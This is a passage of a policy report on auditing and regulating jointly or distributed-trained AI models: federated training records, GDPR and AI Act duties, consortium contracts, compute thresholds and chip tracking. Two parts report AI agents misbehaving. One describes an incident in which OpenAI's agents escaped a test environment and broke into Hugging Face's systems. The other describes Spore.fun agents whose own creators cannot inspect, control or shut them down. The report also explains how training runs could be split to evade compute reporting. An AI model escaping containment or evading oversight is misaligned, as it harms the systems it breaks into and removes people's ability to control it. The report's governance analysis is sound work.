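Biswas and colleagues tested the method on a language model that classified comments as toxic or not. When they gave 20 auditors very different sets of comments, many of their separate estimates pointed the wrong way. Auditors who share counts must also trust one another, because a dishonest auditor can distort the combined result. The researchers reduce this risk by giving less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent from round to round.

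### Records of a shared training run

Test scores measure a model's behaviour but don't show how that behaviour came about. To find out, an auditor needs records from the training run. When several parties train a model together, they have to agree in advance which records to keep.

A fact sheet is a standard description of a project. The template in *FederatedTrust* (2023) covers the project's purpose, the participants, the origin and preparation of the data, each participant's settings, and the model's performance. *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning* (2022) adds evidence to such a sheet. The sender and receiver of a model update both acknowledge it by its hash, and the sheet records any missing acknowledgement. The sheet also stores the size and hash of each participant's dataset, so the hash will not match if a hospital later shows an auditor a different dataset.

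| Record | What an auditor can reconstruct | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log of contributions | Who sent which update in which round, and whether the coordinator used it | Whether the data behind the update was any good |
| Saved updates | Whether the coordinator combined them by the agreed rule | Why a particular update was unusual |
| Saved checkpoints | When a fault or a drop in performance first appeared | Which participant caused it, unless the updates survive too |
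| Dataset description and hash | What the participant reported using, and whether a dataset shown later is the same one | Whether the description was accurate, if nobody may open the data |
| Fact sheet | The purpose, participants, settings and reported results | Anything the participants left out |

These records are most useful together. Suppose the model's accuracy at hospital C fell from 84% to 70% late in training. An auditor could use the checkpoints to find when it fell, then use the log and saved updates to see who contributed in those rounds. If the system used secure aggregation, the auditor could trace the drop to a round but not to a particular participant's update.

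Projects do not always keep these records. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* describes a model trained at three real sites for 50 rounds. The later rounds improved results at some sites and worsened them at others, but the system kept only the final weights, so nobody could test whether an earlier version would have suited a particular site better.

A coordinator that keeps the only log could also alter it. *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) records each round on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to change afterwards. The coordinator still combines the updates, but others can trace its decisions and replay them. In a test with 200 participants and 12 rounds, training a very small model to recognise handwritten digits produced 5,026 ledger entries and 2,413 stored files, about 145 megabytes in all. For Covenant-72B, the accepted updates from a single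 round would take up more than 200 times as much space.

A detailed log can also conflict with privacy. *VeilFL* (2026) points out that taking part in a particular round may itself be sensitive, for example if a hospital joins only when it has treated someone with a certain disease. Its proposed system confirms that an update comes from a registered participant without revealing which one. Repeated violations can lead to action against the participant, but a single violation does not expose its identity, because it could be an accident. An auditor investigating one harmful update might therefore be unable to find out who sent it.

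### Openness and central control

Whether outsiders can inspect a model depends more on what its developers release than on where they trained it. The INTELLECT-1 team released its data and checkpoints, so anyone can search the training text or test earlier versions of the model without asking permission. An auditor with the weights can also run the model independently, without having to trust answers from the developer's service.

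Closed developers hold similar records but often share little. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, quotes average scores from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose: 89% for their models' capabilities, 47% for risks, 31% for efforts to reduce those risks, and 15% for effects on society. These figures are from May 2025 or earlier. Bucknall adds that the last score may be low partly because developers have no good way to measure such effects.

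Outside investigators may get only limited access, even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe the inquiry after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, then spent six days at its offices. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

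How open training is does not depend only on whether it is centralised. The Swiss national model was trained centrally and openly, while Teutonic, a distributed training project on Bittensor, has not disclosed its test data.

A hospital federation can publish its code, weights, fact sheets and site scores, but not its patients' records. An auditor would need permission from every hospital to check those records, which means all 71 sites in the brain-tumour federation. A closed developer could show an auditor its records under a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator or a large customer could insist on this.

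## Who is legally responsible for a jointly trained model

An auditor may find out why a shared model failed without settling who is legally responsible. Suppose a federated model misses part of a patient's tumour. One hospital had outlined tumours wrongly in some training scans, the coordinator's averaging rule included that hospital's updates, a company turned the model into a product, and a surgeon relied on the result. All four contributed to the harm, and each can blame the others.

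The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials shape a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson argued for judging people individually, by what they contributed and what they knew. He rejected blaming the person at the top, who may have had no way of knowing what was going wrong, and blaming the whole group, which lets each member off lightly.

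That standard is hard to apply to a federation, because knowledge and control belong to different parties. In the brain-tumour project, Site 48 could have checked its own outlines but had little influence on the shared model. The coordinator controlled the model but could not examine the outlines.

Commercial supply chains add more parties between the people who train a model and those who use it. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in 2023 that companies in an AI supply chain often face an "accountability horizon", meaning they cannot see beyond their nearest suppliers and customers. A clinic that bought software built on Covenant-72B would know the seller, but probably none of the 70 or more participants who trained the model.

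Legislators can avoid some of this difficulty by attaching duties to a role in advance. Whoever fills the role must perform those duties, no matter how many others contributed. European Union law does this for personal data and, more recently, for AI models.

### Data-protection roles in a hospital federation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives most duties to the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. Parties that make these decisions together are joint controllers. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The roles depend on what each party does, so a party that makes these decisions is a controller even if a contract calls it a processor.

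Suppose three European hospitals and a university train a tumour model together, and a cloud company runs the server that combines the updates.

| Party and activity | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital, keeping its patients' records | Controller | It decides why and how it keeps them |
| The hospitals and the university, training the model | Joint controllers | They choose the task, the data and the method together |
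| The cloud company, running the server | Processor | It follows the partners' instructions |
| A software supplier that never handles the data | Neither | It only provides a tool |

The university may be a joint controller even though it never sees a patient's record. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching door to door, the EU's Court of Justice held that joint controllers do not all need access to the data. In a 2019 case about a shopping website, Fashion ID, it held that a party shares responsibility only for the operations it helps to decide on. The university would therefore share responsibility for the training but not for the hospitals' everyday record-keeping.

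Joint controllers must agree who will do what, including who informs patients and who answers their requests. Patients can still exercise their rights against any of them. If a violation harms a patient, each controller responsible for the harm is liable for all of the compensation. A controller that pays the full amount can then recover the others' shares. For example, a patient awarded €10,000 could collect it all from one hospital. If the university was 70% responsible, the hospital could reclaim €7,000 from it. A controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the harm.

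This rule does much to solve the problem of many hands, because the patient does not have to divide the blame. The patient still has to show that someone broke the GDPR and that this caused the harm. The rule covers only data-protection violations, so if the partners used every record lawfully and the model still missed a tumour, the patient would have to rely on medical negligence or product liability law.

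### When updates and models are personal data

The GDPR applies even if each hospital's records stay inside that hospital, according to *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Data Protection Supervisor and Spanish Data Protection Agency, 2025), a technical paper that does not set official policy. Each hospital needs a legal basis for using its records to train a model. It must also tell patients about the training, use no more data than necessary and keep the data secure.

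According to the paper, federated learning makes it easier for each partner to stop others from reusing its data for a new purpose, and a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data. But the two regulators warn against assuming that updates and models are anonymous. Before training begins, the partners should ask whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what they exchange. The answer depends on the project, as the conflicting research on reconstruction attacks suggests.

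Federated learning also requires more of these assessments than centralised training, because a federation has to assess the local models its members exchange as well as the final model. Local models may reveal more than the final model because each has just been trained on a single member's data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, set out in its Opinion 28/2024 a test for whether a finished model is anonymous. A model trained on personal data passes only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract training data about a person from the model itself or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. The regulator must consider any means someone is reasonably likely to use. A developer that claims its model is anonymous needs documents to support the claim.

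If a hospital federation's model fails this test, every hospital with a copy holds personal data about the other hospitals' patients. Publishing the weights would disclose that data to everyone. If a European hospital's updates contained personal data and went to a server in the United States, where the tumour project had its server, the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad would also apply.

If one hospital trains the model on records it had no legal basis to use, the other partners could lose the model too, even though they had no way to inspect those records. Under the Board's opinion, a regulator can order the deletion of the unlawfully used data or, if that is not enough and the order would be proportionate, of the model itself.

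### Providers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a model on its provider, the person or organisation that develops it or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. This applies whether the provider charges for the model or gives it away, as long as it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act also applies to providers outside the EU.

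Special rules apply to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a working test, which a model passes if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that passes is still excluded if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks, as in the guidelines' example of a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP. A hospital federation's tumour model would be excluded for the same reason.

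According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the law firm Freshfields' account of the guidelines, when several parties build a general-purpose model together, the provider is typically the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. This gives regulators one party to contact, but that party may be unable to verify what the others did. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

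The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists five basic duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the training content, and appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. Releasing the model as open source can exempt a provider from all of these except the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's design and use, license the model so that anyone can use, change and share it, and not monetise it. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, whose providers must also assess and reduce serious risks.

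These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model, and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

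The separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of regulated products, do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The delayed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

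The 2028 date would probably apply to a tumour-outlining product if it needed outside certification as a medical device. Its provider would then have to examine the training data for errors and possible bias. A company selling a federated model could not do this alone, and would need the hospitals to check their records and report what they found.

### What consortium contracts settle

The law leaves partners to divide much of the work and cost among themselves. Few federations publish their contracts, but many EU-funded research projects start from a template agreement called DESCA, which shows how consortia commonly divide work and cost. DESCA was not written for federated learning, so the partners have to work out how its clauses apply to a shared model.

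Under DESCA, the coordinator handles communication with the funder and monitors whether partners meet their obligations, but has no general authority to act for them. Each partner owns the results it produces, and partners jointly own results they cannot separate. Merged weights would probably be jointly owned, because nobody can divide them into one part per hospital. In DESCA's standard version, each joint owner can use shared results for non-commercial research without asking the others. It can also license them to a company if it gives the other owners 45 days' notice and fair compensation. Partners that want to decide on release together therefore have to write that into their agreement.

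DESCA also limits each partner's liability to the others, commonly to one or two times its share of the project's costs, unless that partner caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. A hospital with a €100,000 share might owe the others no more than €100,000 if its careless labelling ruined the model. The limit does not bind patients, because they did not sign the agreement.

Another clause makes each partner solely liable for harm to outsiders caused by its own work or its use of the results. If a hospital used the shared model and missed a tumour, the other partners could argue that the hospital should pay, even if another hospital's labels had caused the error. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who is the human nearest to an automated system and takes the blame despite having had little control over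 it. A fairer contract for a federation would make the partner that caused the error pay, but the partners could apply it only if they had kept records that could show which partner was at fault.

A contract for a federated medical model needs to name the future provider under the AI Act and require each hospital to supply the evidence the provider will need. Otherwise the partners may discover after training that nobody can certify the model.

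### Applying the Act to Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is a useful test case for the AI Act because a named team ran the project but anyone with the right hardware could join. The Commission or a court could disagree with any step of this analysis.

Covenant-72B is probably a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act. It generates text, was trained on a broad range of web pages, and took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP to train, nearly five times the Commission's working threshold for such models. Its scores on exam questions and everyday reasoning also suggest wide ability. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about 21 times Covenant-72B's total, so the strictest duties would not apply unless the Commission designated the model individually.

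Covenant AI would most likely be the provider, because its team designed the run, chose the data and published the model under the Covenant name. The participants helped to develop the model, but contributing updates does not amount to placing a model on the market. A participant that had published its own copy under a different name before the official release might have become a provider itself. Cloudflare supplied storage and Bittensor supplied the network, but neither released the model as its own.

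Covenant AI could argue that it gave the model away for research. The Act covers free models only if they are supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Covenant AI's release probably meets that condition, because Covenant AI is a company and its projects on Bittensor had tradable tokens. A university or a group of volunteers would have a stronger argument.

| Duty | Probably applies? | Reason |
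|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Open-source exemption |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Open-source exemption |
| Representative in the EU | No | Open-source exemption |
| Copyright policy | Yes | The exemption does not cover it |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | The exemption does not cover it |
| Systemic-risk assessment and incident reporting | No | Training used less than 10^25 FLOP |

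The exemption applies only if the model is not monetised. Covenant-72B's weights are free of charge, and its Apache licence lets people use and change them freely. However, the project's token gave investors a way to profit from its success. This is probably not the same as charging for the model, but the Commission has not had to decide a case like it. If the exemption failed, the first three duties would apply.

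Covenant AI is well placed to carry out the two remaining duties because a small team chose the training data. Lidin and colleagues name the main dataset, DCLM, and describe the roughly 14 billion tokens used in the last phase of pre-training: about 27% instructions, 25% ordinary web text, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code and 13% mathematics. A summary of training content could build on that description.

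The Commission could fine Covenant AI for breaching either duty, but it might struggle to collect the fine from a small company with no assets in the EU. The exemption makes this harder by removing the duty to appoint a representative there. The Commission could also require Covenant AI to take down its official copy, but participants and the public would still have their own copies.

A developer that modifies the model does not usually become a provider. The Commission expects this to happen only if the modification of a general-purpose model uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Covenant-72B, that threshold is 1.6×10^23 FLOP. The team's own instruction tuning turned the model into a chat assistant with about 6.5×10^21 FLOP, 4% of the threshold. An outside company could therefore change the model's behaviour considerably without taking on a provider's duties. If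 the company built the result into a high-risk product, the rules for that product would eventually apply.

### When no responsible party can act

*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which such rules can fail. An accountability gap exists when regulators cannot identify anyone to hold responsible. This differs from the problem of many hands, which involves too many candidates, because there may be no candidate at all. An incapacitation gap exists when regulators know who is responsible, but that person cannot change or stop the system.

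Hu and Rong illustrate the incapacitation gap with Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. A Dutch court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison in 2024. The service kept running because its program was on a blockchain that neither he nor the court could alter. Covenant-72B poses a milder version of the same problem. Regulators can identify Covenant AI, but the company cannot recall the published weights.

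The accountability gap is rarer. Hu and Rong's most extreme example is Spore.fun, an experiment they had studied earlier, in which AI agents hold their own cryptocurrency, pay for protected hardware and launch new agents. They report that even the people who started it cannot inspect the agents' processes, seize their money or shut them down. No large training run has reached that point. The teams behind INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B published their names, and even Bittensor depends on three foundation keys for upgrades.

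Hu and Rong go too far in arguing that either gap is enough to defeat rules that work by telling someone what to do. Research they cite found that sanctions sharply reduced the use of Tornado Cash because other companies stopped dealing with it, although the program itself survived. Similarly, regulators could act against companies that host or sell Covenant-72B, even though they could not erase every copy.

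Hu and Rong propose building rules into the protocol, the software that decides which actions a network will accept. A protocol can make a forbidden action fail, whereas a ban relies on the threat of punishment afterwards. Their early examples are two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain. One creates registries of agents' identities and reputations, and agents cannot discover others that are not registered. The other withholds payment for a job until an evaluator has approved the work.

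Both standards are for agents that trade with one another, but a training network could use similar rules. It could accept updates only from registered participants, or pay them only if the latest checkpoint passed a safety test. Gauntlet already screens updates for quality and keeps those it rejects out of the model.

Such rules apply only to participants who stay on the network. Hu and Rong acknowledge that agents could move to a more permissive blockchain, and participants in a training run could do the same. The rules also do little to constrain a participant that already holds the full weights.

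The proposal also gives much power to whoever writes the protocol. Hu and Rong call this risk technocratic capture, and set four conditions for acceptable rules: a legitimate source of authority, a way to challenge and revise them, documentation that people can understand, and protection against control by any one group. These conditions can conflict, because a rule that nobody can change is safe from capture, but any mistake in it may never be corrected.

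Protocol rules would still need support from ordinary law. Hu and Rong expect governments to make demands of the people who build the underlying systems, such as hardware makers and the maintainers of blockchain software, because they are fewer and easier to find. But a rule that blocks harmful actions does not compensate someone a model has already harmed. That person still needs an identifiable party, such as a hospital or company, that can pay.

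## Whether governments can see large distributed training runs

A regulator can hold a model's provider to its duties only if it knows the model exists. Governments have relied on computing power, often called compute, to identify the largest models. A developer has to obtain thousands of specialised chips before it can train such a model, so a government that tracks these chips may learn of the project early. Distributed training makes this harder because the chips no longer have to be in one place.

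### Why regulators count computing power

Three properties make computing power easier to regulate than data or algorithms, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a study of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips. Computing power is detectable because large training runs need buildings full of machines that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable because a government can stop people from buying advanced chips. It is quantifiable because anyone with the records of a run can count its arithmetic operations.

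The chips also come from very few suppliers. As of 2023, TSMC in Taiwan dominated production of the most advanced ones, and Samsung and Intel were the only other manufacturers. A government that wants to track the chips therefore has only a few factories to start from.

The table shows the main thresholds, based on Ansari's account and on Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

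| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency duties, incident reporting, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on the training run and on how the developer managed risk and security |

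New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

All these rules depend on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check a reported total, or to confirm that a developer had disclosed every run. The American order partly made up for this by also requiring reports on any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed, so the government would have known about machines capable of a run that large even if nobody had reported the run.

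### What splitting a run changes

A company that trains a model across its own data centres can tell the regulator how much computing it used in total. It is harder to track a customer that rents chips from several cloud providers. Kryś and colleagues call splitting a training run this way "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking a large bank deposit into smaller ones to avoid a report to the authorities.

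Suppose a law requires each cloud provider to report any customer that uses more than 10^26 operations. If four providers each supply 3 × 10^25, none of them has to report the customer, although it has used 1.2 × 10^26 in total. Splitting a run this way was largely impractical when machines had to exchange gradients at every step. Kryś and colleagues think newer training methods have made it much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Providers could look for signs of a shared run, but only by exchanging information about their customers, which they do not routinely do.

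Open internet projects are easy to find. Covenant AI, for example, needed strangers to join its run and published a report on the result. These projects are also still small. California's threshold is about 200 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B. If the computation in such runs keeps growing about fivefold a year, one would pass the EU's threshold in early 2028 and California's in 2029. The concern about hidden training is therefore mainly about wealthy companies or governments that want to avoid detection.

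### Why the supply of chips still matters

Spreading a run over more sites does not reduce the computation it needs. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect control over chips, including export controls, to remain relevant for the foreseeable future. They also expect the largest cloud companies to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt any training method that works for smaller groups. They suggest that export rules pay more attention to the speed of a chip's memory and the speed of the connections inside each machine, both of which still matter when the machines are far apart.

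Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the regulation of computing power, made a similar argument in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across several sites. A government could track their chip purchases, and cloud providers could share information about large customers. They also argued that companies would have to lay fibre-optic cables to link the sites, which would be easy to notice. That point is weaker now that Covenant-72B's participants have used ordinary connections, although their run was far smaller than a frontier one. The point about ownership does not depend on how the sites are linked.

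Ansari notes that export controls do not show where a chip goes after its sale or who rents time on it, and that some chips have reached restricted buyers through third countries. Very strict controls can also encourage a rival country to develop its own chips faster, according to a game-theory study that Ansari cites.

### The May 2026 study

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that advocates international limits on advanced AI. The study concludes that a well-funded developer could split training runs that exceed the existing thresholds among many small sites, at extra cost.

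This conclusion comes from a simulation, and no published run of this kind has come close to that scale. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times larger, with up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, the largest real run the study could draw on, used roughly a hundredth of the computation of runs that Rahman considers feasible. Rahman treats that model's scores as support for the simulation, but the comparison behind them was not controlled.

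Some of the assumptions also favour a developer hiding the run. The simulated developer has as much fresh text as it needs, is willing to train for up to two years, and has machines that all finish their work on time. Other assumptions are pessimistic, so the estimates could be wrong in either direction. Rahman considers the basic finding robust but the figures above 10^26 operations substantially uncertain.

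A distributed run could also pass a threshold without matching the best models. In the simulation, a very large distributed run gets less benefit from each operation, so its model would be weaker than one trained in a data centre with the same number of operations. Rahman thinks the extra cost makes such runs unattractive today, but that developers might accept it if the rules became much stricter. The study is therefore better evidence that future rules need to account for distributed training than that anyone is hiding a run now.

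### Tracking chips

Rahman argues that governments could see distributed runs again by combining several measures. The table lists Rahman's ratings alongside Ansari's assessment of how ready each measure is. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, because nobody has tested these measures on a real hidden run.

| Measure | Readiness | Effect on private groups | Effect on governments | Burden on everyone else |
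|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | Near-term | High | Medium | Low |
| Time-limited chip licences | Needs research and development | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Whistleblower programmes | Need no new hardware | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Usable now | Medium | Medium | Low |

The easiest place to start is with the billing records cloud providers already keep, which show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up these chip-hours and raise a warning when a customer reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. If the warning came at a quarter of 10^26, all four providers in the earlier example would report the customer, and a regulator could add up the total. One drawback is that the government would learn which companies rent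 large amounts of computing power, which may be commercially sensitive. The method also misses anyone who owns their chips.

A chip registry would cover owners too. Each advanced chip would have a unique identifier, and its owner would have to report buying, selling or scrapping it. Countries already account for nuclear material in a similar way. A registry would be particularly useful against distributed training, which wastes some computing power and so needs more chips than training in a single data centre. Ansari considers the technology close to ready, and the small number of factories makes it practical to record new chips as they are made. Chips already in use would be harder to register because the registry would depend on their owners to report them.

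Rahman rates the burden of a chip registry as low, which may be true of the paperwork. But a full list of who owns advanced chips would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. Ansari cites a warning that an oppressive government could misuse the list.

Location checks would help to keep the registry accurate. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

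maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because a signal travels at most 300 km per millisecond and has to go there and back. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location. Slow connections make a chip look further away than it is, so the method is better at confirming a country or region than a particular building.

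Researchers cited by Ansari estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain secure hardware that could answer the challenges. A version that could withstand serious tampering would need more research.

Rahman expects location checks to prevent hidden distributed training if enough chips have them, because inspectors could find the sites, and a large group of chips that stopped responding to the checks would raise suspicion. This seems too confident, because a location check shows where a chip is but not what it is computing or which other chips it is working with. A cloud company with many small sites would look similar to a hidden training network until someone examined who was using the chips. Companies would also have to reveal where their machines are, which some customers keep secret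 for security reasons.

### Chip licences that expire

A government could also require each chip to hold a digitally signed licence to run. The licence would last for a limited time, and the authority would renew it if the owner followed the rules. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already uses the same basic idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers can pay to unlock.

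Licences could do more than a registry, because they could stop a run as well as reveal it, but they are much further from use. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The total is five and a half to eight years. Rahman points out that most chips already in use could not be upgraded, so they would stay outside the system for as long as they were used.

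A licensing system could work even if it were possible to break. Ansari suggests that it should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies. Governments have better laboratories, so for them it should ensure that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find. This is closer to how nuclear inspection works.

The licences could cause serious political problems, because whoever issued them could slow down or disable other countries' data centres, and most advanced chips are designed in the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for such proposals, has no power to switch off a reactor remotely. Some researchers propose that several governments should have to approve important decisions together, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. A delayed renewal could also disrupt a hospital or bank that had done nothing wrong.

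### Whistleblowers and inspections

One of the most practical measures is a whistleblower programme, which offers rewards and legal protection to anyone who reports a violation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. Such a programme would work well against hidden distributed training, because installing and maintaining machines at hundreds of sites takes many more people than running one building, and any of them could report it.

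Rahman proposes rewarding people who report undeclared training runs, and reports that the US Senate has passed a similar bill for illegal chip exports. Such a programme could start without waiting for new chips. Its main weakness is that it offers little to someone working on a foreign government's secret project, who may face prison for speaking out. Companies would also worry about employees revealing trade secrets, so the programme would need a confidential channel to the regulator.

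Inspectors can visit a site to check what a registry or an informant has reported. Rahman cites the nuclear site inspections that the United States and Russia carried out in each other's territory, up to 18 a year. Inspecting a single site could reveal a wider network, since the machines there have to communicate with the rest. But inspections take a lot of staff time and give only occasional snapshots. They can also expose a company's designs and its customers' data. If some sites were in ordinary offices or homes, inspectors would need strong legal grounds to enter them.

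Finding the machines may not prove what they were used for. A proposal cited by Ansari would have chips regularly record a hash of the weights they were training, so that inspectors could sample chips and compare their records with the developer's account. The method builds on proof-of-learning and still needs research before inspectors could rely on it.

More broadly, Ansari finds that the measures ready now mostly collect records or apply administrative rules, while those an international treaty would need most, such as counting operations on the chip itself, are the least developed. They also depend on chip production staying concentrated in a few companies, and China is investing heavily to end its dependence on those companies.

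Some critics doubt that governments should try to detect large distributed training runs. According to Ansari, Mueller argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", and that controlling it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. This argument is strong against monitoring every computer but weaker against a registry of the most advanced chips, which come from a few factories and mostly go to large buyers. But Ansari accepts that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

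### Capable models below the thresholds

Even a regulator who could count every operation perfectly might not be able to tell from the total which models are dangerous. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer reported on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (Kaplan, 2026). The figure includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

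Anthropic trained all these models itself, so they fell below California's threshold without anyone splitting a run. The state's law can still apply to Anthropic, because one model above the threshold is enough to cover its developer and, according to a reply in the same discussion, the company's largest models probably used more than 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it may cover many of the other models. But a rule that applied only to individual models above 10^26 would miss some of the most capable systems of 2026.

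More efficient training also helps anyone with fewer chips. A 2024 estimate used by Rahman implies that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. It would drop below the EU's threshold soon afterwards. backslashN considers Anthropic's statement bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. According to the reply, that depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. This is right, but nobody knows the amount in advance, and it will fall as methods improve.

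Raising or lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. Hyperdimensional pointed out that a fixed threshold covers more small companies as computing gets cheaper. If legislators raise it to spare them, it misses more of the models that reach the same ability with less computation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have spared small companies as prices fell by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, but it would still have missed capable models that were cheap to train.

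Thresholds also don't count computation used after training. A model can often give better answers when it works on a question for longer, and a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers at much lower cost. Hooker, another critic whom Ansari cites, calls the relationship between computation and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds short-sighted.

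### Rules based on capability or on the developer

A rule could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help. It would treat models from data centres and open networks alike, and it would not become outdated as training became more efficient. But testers need the model first, and by then a distributed project's participants may all hold copies. Testers can also miss an ability that better instructions or further training would bring out.

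Loss, the measure of a model's prediction errors, is available earlier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not go past each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its initial training. But it does not capture what reinforcement learning adds later, and Kaplan warns that companies could game the measure or shift more effort to that later stage. A regulator would also need access to a developer's internal results to check the figure, so it would not help to find a hidden run.

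Another option is to regulate the developer. A company with a large research budget or stock of chips would have duties covering all its models, including small ones and those it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems to check such figures. A regulator would learn more about a company from these measures than from a single figure for training compute, but they are easiest to apply to companies that are already well known.

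California may move in this direction. Its AI safety law, SB 53, relies on companies to disclose how they manage risk and on government bodies to check what they say, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the state decided the law's reporting threshold did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In November 2026, California published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing both during training and before release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law.

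Rules for developers fit multi-party training poorly. Covenant AI was a small company, and other people owned most of the computing power in its run. A rule based on revenue or on chips owned would probably not have covered it, while a rule for every AI company could impose heavy costs on a hospital federation. A compute threshold can still help if it applies to the whole run and the coordinator must report the total across all participants. The regulator could then test a checkpoint and decide on further duties before the project publishes the model.

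## Correcting, withdrawing and stopping a deployed model

Tests before release miss some faults, so someone has to be able to correct or withdraw a model after people have come to depend on it. The difficulty depends mainly on how many copies exist and who controls them.

### What the AI Act asks of human oversight

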